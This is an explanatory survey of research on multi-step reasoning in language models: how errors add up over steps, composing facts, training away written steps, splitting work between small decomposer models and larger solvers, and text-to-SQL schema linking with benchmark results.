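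Part of the proof is a simple rule about how errors add up. If p₁ is the probability that the model gets step 1 wrong, p₂ the probability that it gets step 2 wrong when step 1 was right, and so on for k steps, then

> probability of a wrong final answer ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

If the final answer is wrong, some step was the first to fail, and the model was working with correct results until then. The probability of a wrong answer is therefore at most the sum of the steps' error rates on correct inputs. Five steps with an error rate of 2% each give a wrong answer at most 10% of the time, or 9.6% if the errors are independent. For fifty such steps, the sum reaches 100% and no longer provides a useful limit, while independent errors would make about 64% of the answers wrong.

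Both the theorem and the rule concern a model that writes its intermediate results when it answers a question, not just during training. The network in the proof (an older recurrent design, not a transformer) feeds each result back into its input before starting the next step. Curie was trained on the sub-tasks but didn't write intermediate results when answering, so neither the theorem nor the rule applies to it. The restaurant result, where Curie scored clearly above chance only after training on all the sub-tasks, looks a little like the parity puzzle, but the proof doesn't explain it.

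### Combining facts that the model learned separately

In parity and the shell game, the input contains everything the model needs. In the travel task, the model also has to use facts stored in its weights, and it had seen the facts about the test cities only on their own.

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied this with small transformers trained from scratch on invented facts. It distinguished two kinds of question. In *comparison*, as in the London and Lisbon example, the model looks up a value for each of two things and compares them. In *composition*, the first fact determines which fact to look up next. "What is the average temperature in the capital of Portugal?" is a composition question, because the model has to identify Lisbon before it can look up the city's temperature, 17.5C.

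The training data contained all the single facts and some of the conclusions that follow from them. The researchers then tested the models on new conclusions:

| Type of question | Both facts had appeared in other conclusions | Facts seen only on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Learned, after very long training | Learned, after very long training |
| Composition | Learned, after very long training | 0%, even after 2 million updates |

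"Very long" means far beyond the point where a developer would normally stop. In one composition run, the model had memorised its training data after about 14,000 updates, but by then it had never got more than 9.2% of the new conclusions right. It became nearly perfect on them only after about 50 times as much training. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

Wang and colleagues traced the difference between the two kinds of question to where the network stores facts. For a comparison, it looks up both values at the same time in the lower layers and compares them in the upper layers. It needs only the facts stored in the lower layers, which include those seen only on their own in training. For a composition question, the lower layers find Lisbon and the upper layers then look up its temperature, so the upper layers need their own copy of that fact. Training doesn't create that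 copy unless the fact has already served as the second step in some other question.

The city questions are comparisons, so it makes sense that Curie could apply its skill to cities it had never practised on. But Curie didn't need extremely long training, and the amount of practice may explain why. Wang and colleagues found that the delay shrinks as the number of conclusions per fact rises. With 18 conclusions per fact, their composition model reached 96.7% on new conclusions before it had finished memorising its data. Curie's training set had about 19 comparisons for every fact about the training cities, counting different wordings of the same comparison only once.

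Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, got much worse results with comparisons. They trained models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people (millions in some runs), then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. A model that could state everyone's birth month perfectly still failed to learn whether a person was born in an even month, despite 25,000 practice questions. Models also barely beat guessing when asked which of two people went to the better university on a fixed ranking of 100 universities, even with 2.5 million practice questions. Both tasks became feasible when the models first wrote down the relevant fact. Adding examples of this written step to the training data did not improve answers given without it.

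It is hard to say exactly why Wang and colleagues succeeded at comparison where Allen-Zhu and Li failed. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues kept training their models long after the models had memorised everything. They also used 20 ordered values per attribute, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to learn an arbitrary ranking of up to 100 items.

Curie's task was easier than that of either group of models. Curie could already compare numbers such as 22 and 6, and its questions only involved cities at least 10°C apart, so a rough idea of which places are warm would often have been enough. Its training text before fine-tuning also included a great deal about real cities, probably including direct comparisons of their climates. Allen-Zhu and Li used invented people because this kind of earlier exposure can't be ruled out with real ones. The restaurants are a fairer parallel, since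 their random distances could not have appeared in the earlier training text. Curie got about three quarters of the restaurant comparisons right, which is better than Allen-Zhu and Li's results would suggest but much worse than its result on cities.

Models can struggle to combine facts without writing out the steps, even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), a later part of the same series, reports on 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on at least a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and the model had to supply Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years gives 33%, and no model reliably did better. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained nothing else, but lost most of that advantage when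 it also included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

Such a network is easily deep enough for two lookups in a row, so the obstacle here is what the models had learned. Allen-Zhu tested them before any fine-tuning, and recommends putting simple two-step examples into the training data early, because a missing skill can be hard to add later. A short fine-tuning run on a finished model may therefore fail to teach composition.

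Wang and colleagues did find one task where storing facts in the weights worked much better than putting them in the prompt. The model had to compare two items whose values it had never seen, by finding two other items that linked them. Each of those linking items appeared in more than 900 facts on average. After very long training, their small model got 99.3% right. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the facts in the prompt, got 37.3% at best, where guessing gives 33.3%, and they did worse when they wrote out their reasoning. Both came out before the first reasoning models, and a current reasoning model might do far better. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) also casts doubt on how widely such training helps. It found that very long training mainly fits memorised facts into a line of reasoning that the network already has, and that the result doesn't carry over to new facts as well as the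 researchers had expected.

### Taking the written steps away

Another option is to teach a model to write the steps and then train it to answer without them. Yuntian Deng and colleagues proposed two such methods in 2023 and 2024. One distils a model that writes its reasoning into one that answers directly. The other starts with full chains and removes the steps in stages. In the running example, the model would first learn to write both temperatures, the comparison and "Lisbon". The next round of training would leave out London's temperature, and later rounds would remove more until only "Lisbon" remained.

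Such training can help a model find the right weights, but it adds no layers. He and colleagues point out that the finished model still answers in one pass, so it has the same limits as a model never trained on chains of thought. By their theorems, no training method can compress the reasoning for a serial task into a fixed number of tokens. Adding meaningless filler tokens before the answer doesn't remove this limit, because the model doesn't use them to pass on results. A trainer can safely remove only the steps that don't depend on one another.

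Other researchers train models to work through intermediate steps without writing them in words. Coconut, a 2024 method, feeds the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, back in as the next input where the model would otherwise write a token. Training again replaces the written steps in stages. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) note in *BDH-CQ* that this gradual replacement was essential to Coconut's results and accounted for much of the benefit on logic problems. Each round through the network adds depth, but the number of rounds has to grow with the problem, as the length of a written chain would.

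These methods don't work equally well in small models. *Tyler* (2026) compared several of them on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. SoftCoT averaged 31.6% across the tests, 6.6 points below ordinary written reasoning, while MemGen scored 2.9 points above it. All the wordless methods used about the same total number of written and unwritten steps, so the gap between them doesn't come from some using more steps.

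The smallest recent example is BDH-CQ, a non-transformer model with 150 million parameters. Engdahl and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Pathway, published it in August 2026. The model reads a few worked examples into a memory, then repeatedly updates an internal workspace and turns only the final state into an answer. They tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. With two attempts per puzzle, it solved 29.5% of the 400 public evaluation tasks. Its score rose with more rounds of internal computation, from 21% at the low setting to 27% at the medium one.

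The researchers put the cost at $0.0007 per task, although elsewhere in the paper they give about $0.0027 for the deployed system at a setting with the same score. Both figures are very low, but the score is far from the best available. According to TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT*, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% to 98% of the tasks at around $0.50 to $0.60 per task.

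BDH-CQ also had trouble combining two skills it had mastered separately. It passed all 72 tests of moving a small pattern to a marked position and all 72 of mirroring a pattern, but only 47 of 72 when it had to do both. It passed all 72 when it had to move and rotate the pattern. The model also did worse on longer problems. It handled frames nested up to four deep almost perfectly, but at a depth of five it got 29 of 36 outputs right. In a separate test on 24 puzzles of that depth, adding one worked example with five frames raised its score from 19 to 24. So some of its failures came from a lack of suitable examples, and it could take more steps than it had first appeared to.

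The model learned from a large collection of similar puzzles, some of them private, so it resembles a small model fine-tuned for one kind of task more than a general reasoner. Engdahl and colleagues say they kept the evaluation puzzles out of its training, whereas HRM, an earlier small model of this type, trained on the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* concluded that most of HRM's performance came from memorising solutions to those tasks. Two of the BDH-CQ paper's co-authors from outside Pathway reproduced the 29.5% without access to the weights, but Pathway has not released the full training recipe.

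An overseer has much less to check when there are no steps to read. If Curie recommends London to somebody who hates the cold, the answer doesn't reveal whether the mistake came from a wrong temperature, a misinterpreted preference or a guess. Asking for the temperature separately would show whether Curie can give it, but not whether Curie used it in the answer. Automatic checkers have the same difficulty. He and colleagues show that a model can grade a chain in a single pass if each step follows directly from a few earlier ones, but a model given only the conclusion must be able to solve the problem itself. Written chains are an imperfect record too, because they often omit the real reasons for a model's answer. Wang and colleagues could read some intermediate results from their network's internal activity, but their model was small and trained on made-up facts. For larger systems, Engdahl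 and colleagues suggest having the model write out its steps again whenever somebody needs to verify them.

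## Which steps can a small model take over?

Once a model writes out its steps, another model can read them, so a company could train a small model for some steps and pay for a large one only where necessary. Most research on this divides the work between a decomposer, which splits the problem into steps, and a solver, which carries them out. In most tests, a small model could take over the splitting with little loss, but not the solving. The usual explanation, that solving requires stored knowledge and splitting doesn't, fits only some of the results, and on some tasks splitting is harder than solving.

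### How a decomposer and a solver work together

Shridhar and colleagues trained such a pair on the maths problems in GSM8K. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre, and the question is how many bolts that makes in total. The two models deal with it like this:

| Model | What it reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposer | The problem | How many bolts of white fibre does it take? How many bolts in total does it take? |
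| Solver | The problem and the first sub-question | 2 / 2 = 1 bolt |
| Solver | The problem, both sub-questions and its own first answer | 2 + 1 = 3 bolts |

A program then takes the number in the last answer as the result.

The training data were about 7,500 problems with solutions written by people, and GPT-3 had added a sub-question for every step. The decomposer learned to produce the sub-questions from the problem alone. The solver learned to produce each step from the problem, the sub-questions so far and the *correct* earlier steps. In use, the solver has to rely on its own earlier answers instead. If it gets the amount of white fibre wrong, it will almost certainly get the total wrong too, so the rule about adding up error rates applies.

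### Two small models on school maths

Shridhar and colleagues used versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The largest one they tested on GSM8K, GPT-2 Large, has 774 million parameters:

| GPT-2 Large | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Trained on final answers only | 4.62% |
| Trained on written steps | 14.10% |
| One model writes both sub-questions and answers | 13.25% |
| Separate decomposer and solver | 17.89% |
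| Solver with sub-questions from GPT-3 | 21.08% |
| Solver trained with sub-questions but tested without them | 8.18% |

These scores are very low by current standards, but the differences between them are informative. Training on written steps tripled the score, and splitting the work between two models added less than four points. Even that gain may come partly from size, because the two models together have about 1.5 billion parameters and the researchers report no GSM8K score for a single model that large. When one model wrote both the sub-questions and the answers, it did no better than a model trained on steps alone.

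The paper's claim that GPT-2 Large can match a model almost ten times its size is based on GPT-2 Large scoring 21.08%, compared with 21.00% for a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on the human solutions. But GPT-2 Large scored 21.08% only when the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 supplied the sub-questions at test time. With its own decomposer, it scored three points lower.

The 8.18% comes from an attempt to do without the decomposer. The researchers trained the solver to write out the whole chain of steps when it got the last sub-question, hoping it would learn to split problems by itself. This solver did worse than the model that had never seen a sub-question. Curie worked without written sub-tasks at test time, but its questions about cities all had the same structure, whereas each maths problem needs its own plan.

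GPT-2 was also poor at decomposing problems, producing the right number of sub-questions for only 42% of them. This rose to 80% when the researchers supplied the equations from the correct solution, which suggests that splitting a problem well takes some idea of how to solve it. In practice, they had to train a third small model to predict the equations, and its predictions helped even though they were often wrong. *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models* later trained GPT-2 models of several sizes as decomposers, partly with reinforcement learning. Larger models then used the sub-questions to try to solve the problems, and the best GPT-2 decomposer remained well behind ChatGPT.

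But on SVAMP, another set of maths word problems, GPT-2 Large scored lower as a decomposer and solver (18.1%) than when trained on ordinary chains of thought (23.6%). The two smaller versions of GPT-2 scored higher as a decomposer and solver.

Sub-questions can help a large model too. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5% on GSM8K using an ordinary chain of thought and 47.1% when it first wrote sub-questions and then answered them. Wei and colleagues had reached 46.9% with eight ordinary chain-of-thought examples, so the sub-questions may mainly have compensated for having only one example.

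### Replacing one half at a time

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-or-Conquer?*, compared the two roles more directly. They started with GPT-3.5 Turbo as both decomposer and solver. They then trained Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on GPT-3.5's outputs for one role and used it in that role instead. The decomposer wrote at most three sub-questions, and the solver answered them and then the original question. They tested the models on GSM8K; DROP, which asks questions about a passage of text; and Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each combine two facts.

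| Decomposer | Solver | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna as released | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna, trained | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna as released | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

(The DROP figures measure how far the answers overlap with the correct ones.)

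The trained decomposer was about as good as its teacher, and the trained solver was much worse. On GSM8K, though, training helped the solver far more than the decomposer. Untrained Vicuna could already split maths problems almost as well as GPT-3.5, so there was little to improve. As a solver, it started 37 points behind, and training recovered 21 of them. On DROP, training made the solver worse.

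Wu and colleagues also report that splitting the question raised GPT-3.5's own score on GSM8K from 20.3% in a single stage to 65.1%. The 20.3% baseline is weak, far below what the older GPT-3 had reached with a chain-of-thought prompt. They list costs of about one cent for the single-stage run and 76 cents for the two-stage run, so the single-stage model presumably wrote hardly any reasoning. Most of the gain therefore probably came from writing out reasoning steps at all rather than from splitting the question.

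The small decomposer saves less money than one might expect:

| Cost of the whole test | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 in both roles | $0.76 | $1.69 |
| Trained Vicuna as decomposer | $0.63 | $1.02 |
| Saving | 17% | 40% |

Decomposition became more than 90% cheaper, but the large solver still processed and generated as many tokens as before. The overall saving is larger on DROP, where decomposition made up 43% of the original bill because the decomposer also has to process the passage. Replacing the solver instead would have cut the GSM8K bill by about 71% but lowered accuracy by 16 points. The cost figures are estimates, since Wu and colleagues assumed that GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters and scaled its price down in proportion to Vicuna's size.

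### Does the skill carry over?

A decomposer would be more useful if a company could train it once and use it for many tasks. Wu and colleagues tested this by training on one dataset and testing on the other, this time using the datasets' correct answers to select or improve the training examples:

| | Trained on GSM8K, tested on DROP | Trained on DROP, tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 in both roles, no training | 55.7 | 65.1 |
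| Small decomposer | 51.1 | 63.2 |
| Small solver | 8.0 | 11.3 |

They conclude that learning to split problems generalises to other datasets, while learning to solve them doesn't. But the untrained Vicuna had already scored 47.1 on DROP and 62.9 on GSM8K as a decomposer, so training on maths added only about four points on DROP, and training on DROP added nothing on maths. The decomposer mostly kept the skill it already had rather than transferring a new one, whereas the solver lost more than half of its earlier ability on the dataset it hadn't trained on.

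The trained decomposer also worked with other solvers, though it helped the strongest one least. On a smaller set of GSM8K problems, GPT-4 solved 91.5% with sub-questions from the trained Vicuna and 88.5% with those from the untrained one. GPT-3.5 solved 66.5% and 57.0%, respectively.

Training a model to decompose questions can make it much worse at solving them. When Wu and colleagues used their trained decomposer as a solver, its accuracy fell from 28.4% to 6.0% on GSM8K, from 26.6% to 7.9% on DROP, and from 32.8% to 17.6% on Bamboogle. A company that wants a small model in both roles could therefore keep two separately trained copies or, more cheaply, train two *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that attach to one shared model, and switch between them.

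### All the sub-questions at once, or one at a time?

In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the decomposer wrote its whole list before the solver began. The alternative is to look at each answer before asking the next question. The researchers compared the two, using GPT-3.5 for both roles:

| | GSM8K | Input tokens | Bamboogle | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list first | 65.1% | 355,302 | 54.4% | 15,106 |
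| One at a time | 62.9% | 823,886 | 53.6% | 59,792 |

The difference on Bamboogle is one question out of 125. Asking questions one at a time was no more accurate on these tests, and it used two to four times as many input tokens.

A fixed list works here because a sub-question can refer to an earlier answer before it is known. To find out when the world's longest bridge opened, the decomposer can output one question about the bridge's name and another about when "it" opened. A list is less suitable when the choice of the next question depends on an earlier answer. For example, a help desk has no reason to ask about repair costs until it knows whether the warranty has expired.

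Juneja, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning*, fine-tuned a decomposer of 13 billion parameters to guide a larger solver. The solver first attempts the whole problem. The decomposer reads the attempt and writes sub-questions that address its weaknesses, and the solver answers those before trying the problem again. They first trained the decomposer on 7,000 examples with sub-questions from a large model, then used reinforcement learning. The rewards depended partly on whether the sub-questions covered the quantities in the problem and whether the solver reached the right answer.

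The solver was text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, its accuracy rose from 41.6% with an ordinary chain of thought to 54.5% with the small trained decomposer's sub-questions. It reached 45.4% when it wrote its own sub-questions, so the small trained decomposer was better than the large untrained one. Showing the decomposer the solver's attempt hardly mattered on AQuA, where accuracy without it was 53.2%. It mattered more in number theory, where accuracy was 26.1% with the attempt and 18.4% without. The method still failed when the solver couldn't yet answer a sub-question, because the decomposer had no way to change the remaining ones.

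Juneja and colleagues also say that training the decomposer is far more effective than training the solver, but their evidence is weak. With a small solver, also of 13 billion parameters, AQuA accuracy was 22.0% when they trained the decomposer and 19.4% when they trained the solver instead. Both scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing, since AQuA questions have five options.

### Is stored knowledge the reason?

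Wu and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a small model can learn a general way of splitting questions from a few thousand examples, but can't absorb all the facts that a large model has stored. Their example is the question of who is older, Messi or Ronaldo. Anyone who understands the question can split it into two questions about age and a comparison, but answering it takes knowledge of the two players.

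Bamboogle fits this account, because its questions are about facts and training on GPT-3.5's answers did not improve the small solver. The restaurant and retrieval experiments also showed that it is hard to get new facts into a model's weights in a usable form.

DROP doesn't fit this explanation, because its passages contain the facts. The appendix to *Divide-or-Conquer?* suggests a different cause. The researchers had trained the solver to write the answers to the sub-questions before its final answer, and it often gave one of those as the final answer. When they trained it to give only the final answer, its score on DROP rose from 13.4 to 53.2, close to the 55.7 of the large decomposer and solver together. Trained on the dataset's own correct answers, it scored 72.6 with sub-questions and 72.3 without them, so end-to-end training of the small model beat the large pair on DROP. On GSM8K,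 training the solver to give only the final answer lowered its score from 49.0% to 5.5%, because the model needs to write out its calculations there.

School maths also requires little stored knowledge. The robe problem requires only halving 2 and adding 1, yet one of the trained Vicuna solvers got it wrong. The solver had already found that the robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and 1 bolt of white, but a redundant sub-question on its list repeated the step of finding how much white fibre is half the blue. At that step it calculated a total of 4, and then gave 12 as its final answer.

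In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that required neither stored knowledge nor planning. The prompt listed words, each with a number. Each turn then named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All models except the smallest, which had 4 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn, but larger models lasted many more turns before making a mistake. Even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had a wrong total more than half the time within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning first. Since every model had the same plan and the same facts, stored knowledge cannot explain the larger models' advantage.

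If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of no mistake is

> H ≈ ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A solver that gets 98% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 34 steps without an error. At 99% accuracy this rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693. A small solver that looks nearly as good as a large one on single sub-questions may therefore be much worse on a long task. These figures assume that accuracy stays constant, which is too optimistic for many models. Sinha and colleagues found that a model makes more mistakes when it can see its earlier ones, although models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem.

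Solving is harder to hand over to a small model than decomposing, partly because it requires more knowledge, and partly because of reliability and the format of the training data. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025), in which a large model split up questions about long documents, showed that even a small model without fine-tuning can be a good solver when the facts are in the prompt and each job is short. Another likely reason is that a strong solver can cope with poor sub-questions, as GPT-4 did, whereas a decomposer that has already finished its list of sub-questions can't correct the solver's arithmetic mistakes.

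### Newer small models

Nobody appears to have repeated the *Divide-or-Conquer?* experiment with the small models and large reasoning models of 2026. Several recent studies test parts of the idea, often calling the two roles *planner* and *executor*. A planner usually decides how to split the task and also which tools or models to call.

Planners can be very small when they have only a few options. *MAO-ARAG* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter planner to choose among seven modules for answering a question, such as searching Wikipedia or splitting the question up. It then distilled the planner into a 0.5-billion-parameter model, which after further reinforcement learning had an average score of 53.9, compared with 54.2 for the larger planner. Replacing GPT-4o mini, which did the work inside the modules, with GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4.1 nano lowered the score to about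 48. The result is not strong evidence for small decomposers, because GPT-4o mini wrote the sub-questions and the small model only decided whether to ask for them.

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason about a task and decide at each step whether to search the web, run code or call another model, which can be as large as GPT-5. Training rewarded correct answers, low cost and short waiting times. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the system scored 37.1% against 35.1% for GPT-5, at less than half the cost. On a test of customer-service tasks, it called GPT-5 in only about 40% of the steps and still beat an agent that used GPT-5 throughout. The division of labour doesn't depend on GPT-5, which much stronger models have since replaced.

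Without training, a weak planner can severely limit the whole system. *PEAR* (2025) combined off-the-shelf models and found that the choice of planner mattered more than the choice of executor. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, the system scored only about 30%, and a stronger executor didn't help. A strong reasoner isn't always a good planner. In *Memento* (2025), a system with OpenAI's o3 as executor scored 70.9% with GPT-4.1 as planner and 63.0% with o3 as planner. As planner, o3 often answered the question itself instead of planning, or wrote a plan so long that it misled the executor.

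A newer small model can also learn both to split a task and to solve the parts. In *D-CORE*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3, a family of open reasoning models, on tasks that require several calls to outside tools over a conversation. The models rarely split these tasks into parts and instead wrote long reflections on their own reasoning, with little effect. The researchers gave the 8-billion-parameter version the correct sequence of tool calls for each training task, had it split the task and solve each part, and then trained it on the combined results. After a further round of reinforcement learning, its score on multi-turn tasks rose from 33.0% to 63.8%.

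As a side effect, learning to split tasks also made the model re-examine its work less and produce nearly identical attempts at a given task. Reinforcement learning relies on comparing better and worse attempts, so it had almost no signal to learn from. Xu and colleagues solved this by adding a bonus for less predictable tokens whenever all the attempts earned the same reward.

Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, asked what makes a decomposition good. In their tasks, a system sees examples of lists before and after an unknown series of operations and has to write a program that performs those operations. In one example, the program turns [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4] by subtracting 2 from every number, keeping the positive results and doubling them. The decomposer predicts the list after the next operation, here [7, -1, 2,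 -2, -1], and the solver writes the operation that produces it.

The researchers trained one decomposer to copy the intermediate lists from the reference solutions. They trained another on the same lists but also rewarded it when its predictions made the right operation easier for the solver to find. Both decomposers worked with the same solver:

| | Copies the reference | Also trained against the solver |
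|---|---|---|
| Intermediate list matches the reference | 79.2% | 31.7% |
| Solver writes the right operation | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| Whole task solved | 66.5% | 73.6% |

The decomposer that agreed less with the reference was more useful. The effect was similar but smaller when Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, served as both decomposer and solver. It solved 61 of 200 tasks after ordinary training and 69 after training against the solver, with one run of each. The extra training made no difference on text-editing tasks where the steps have a fixed order.

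A company that switches to a new solver may therefore need to retrain its decomposer, even though the one in *Divide-or-Conquer?* worked well with several solvers. Decomposing is usually easier than solving, but on the list tasks it was harder. When Zenkner and colleagues gave their small solver the correct intermediate lists, it solved 94.7% of the tasks, so most of the failures came from the decomposer. To predict the next list, the decomposer has to work out a good part of the hidden program, whereas splitting the robe problem takes little more than careful reading.

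## How do small models trained on sub-tasks compare with large models on practical work?

Small fine-tuned models have matched or beaten much larger prompted models on several practical tasks. Most of the studies that found this tested *specialisation*, meaning training a model on the job it will do. Few tested whether splitting the job into sub-tasks improved results further. The clearest test of splitting used database queries.

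### Two models for one database question

Many organisations keep their records in databases that people search with a language called SQL. A *text-to-SQL* system takes a question in plain English and writes the SQL query that finds the answer. To do this, it needs the database's *schema*, the list of its tables and their columns. If somebody asks which employees earn more than their managers, the work splits into two sub-tasks:

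| Sub-task | What the model reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Schema linking | The question and the full schema | The relevant tables: employees, manages |
| Query writing | The question and those two tables | The SQL query |

Schema linking was the most common point of failure for early large models. Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *DIN-SQL*, examined the errors OpenAI's Codex made on a sample of 500 questions. Asked for the average and maximum capacities of all stadiums, Codex used a column called "average" instead of averaging the capacities. DIN-SQL uses a series of prompts, without any training, to link the schema, classify the question and split it if necessary, write the query, and check it. On the development set of Spider, a collection of 10,181 questions about 200 databases, GPT-4's queries returned the same result as the reference query 67.4% of the time with an ordinary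 few-shot prompt and 74.2% of the time with DIN-SQL, according to the same researchers' next paper.

In that next paper, Pourreza and Rafiei (2024), in *DTS-SQL*, trained two small models for the two sub-tasks. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model learned to name the relevant tables, and another learned to write the query from those tables alone. The linking data needed no extra annotation, because a program could read the right tables off the reference queries. For comparison, the researchers trained a single copy to write the query directly from the full schema. They did all this with two open models:

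| Spider development set | DeepSeek 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| One model, full schema | 82.1% | 71.9% |
| Two models, linking then writing | 85.5% | 78.6% |
| Query writer given the correct tables | 90.3% | 86.6% |

This comparison tests decomposition because both sides started from the same model and the same questions, but the two-model version has twice as many parameters in total, and the reported results don't include a single 14-billion-parameter model. The choice of starting model mattered more than the split. An earlier Llama 2 model of the same size, trained in one stage, had scored 66.7%, about 15 points below DeepSeek.

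On Spider's test set, the DeepSeek pair scored 84.4%, while GPT-4 scored 85.3% with DIN-SQL and 86.6% with DAIL-SQL, another prompting method. The small models outscored GPT-4 on BIRD, a harder collection with larger and messier databases. In 2024, BIRD's leaderboard page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, listed the DeepSeek pair at 60.3%, DAIL-SQL at 57.4% and DIN-SQL at 55.9%. So two specialised 7-billion-parameter models could do about as well as a prompted GPT-4.

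### When is a separate linking step worth it?

A query can't be right if the linker has thrown away a table it needs. Let r be the share of questions for which the linker keeps everything necessary, a_short the writer's accuracy on a correctly shortened schema, and a_full its accuracy on the full one. Accuracy with linking is then roughly r × a_short, and linking helps only if

> r > a_full / a_short

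By the figures above, the linker has to keep everything necessary for 91% of questions to help DeepSeek, but for only 83% to help Mistral. The trained linkers named exactly the right tables for 93.1% of questions for DeepSeek and 91.1% for Mistral. Using those figures as r, the rule predicts 84.1% for DeepSeek and 78.9% for Mistral, close to the measured 85.5% and 78.6%. The rule also explains why Mistral gained more, since the full schema had reduced its accuracy more.

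If the full schema barely confuses a model, the required r is close to 100%, and almost any linker will do harm. Maamari, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) make essentially this case in *The Death of Schema Linking?*. They gave 12 models every column that a query needed and added more and more irrelevant ones. The models that were best at writing SQL were also the least distracted. The gap between the best and worst models grew from about 14 points with no irrelevant columns to about 28 points when 99% of the columns were irrelevant.

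The researchers then tried four real linking methods. The most aggressive kept all the necessary columns for only 77% of questions, and the most cautious for 90%. Some linking helped weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B, but every method made Gemini 1.5 Pro worse. Maamari and colleagues therefore left the step out of their system, which came first on BIRD at the time with 71.8%. They recommend omitting it only if the whole schema fits into the prompt. Their experiments used about 150 questions, a tenth of BIRD's development set, so small differences between models may be noise.

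*Rethinking Schema Linking* (Nahid, Rafiei and colleagues, 2025) reports different results. Its method searches once from tables to columns and once from columns to tables, then merges the two lists to reduce the risk of missing a table or column the query needs. On BIRD, this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 5.4 points to 51.1%, whereas linking had made almost no difference to that model in the earlier study. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 5.8 points, but Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest of the four models, gained only 3.0. Qwen had to shorten the schema itself and was the worst of the four at doing so, which may have offset any extra benefit a weak model gets from a shorter schema.

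The newest evidence supports the sceptics of schema linking. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on all 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set, and linking never improved accuracy significantly. A simple word-matching linker lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by 4.2 points, and a better linker, which found 96.5% of the necessary tables, made no detectable difference. One reason may be that five of the 11 databases have six tables or fewer, leaving a linker little to remove. The only addition that consistently helped was running the query and having the model repair it if it failed.

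None of these three studies trained a linker, so they don't contradict the DTS-SQL result, but they suggest that the gain from DTS-SQL would shrink with a better query writer. Linking is still hard to avoid in very large databases, because some company systems have millions of columns, too many to fit in a prompt.

### Database benchmarks in 2026

By 2026, the strongest small text-to-SQL models had mostly dropped the two-stage design. The scores below come from BIRD's leaderboard page, the software company Databricks' report *A State-of-the-Art SQL Reasoning Model using RLVR* (2025), The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, and Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL*.

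| System | Date of score | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| DTS-SQL, two fine-tuned 7B models | February 2024 | 60.3% |
| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, one fine-tuned 7B model | September 2025 | 70.4% |
| Databricks, one fine-tuned 32B model | September 2025 | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | June 2026 | about 70.9% |
| GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting | June 2026 | about 72.8% |
| Gemini-SQL2, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro | June 2026 | 80.0% |
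| Best entry on the leaderboard | August 2026 | 82% |
| Human experts | | 93.0% |

A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model was about level with two leading general models from the first half of 2026, and ten or more points behind the best specialised system. The comparison is rough because the entries did not all follow the same rules. For instance, the Arctic and Databricks models generated several queries and chose one by vote. Without voting, the Databricks model scored 73.6%. BIRD's track for single trained models also restricts retrieval, preprocessing and agent frameworks, according to Google Cloud. Google has not published a paper on Gemini-SQL2, so it is unclear how much of its score comes from extra training.

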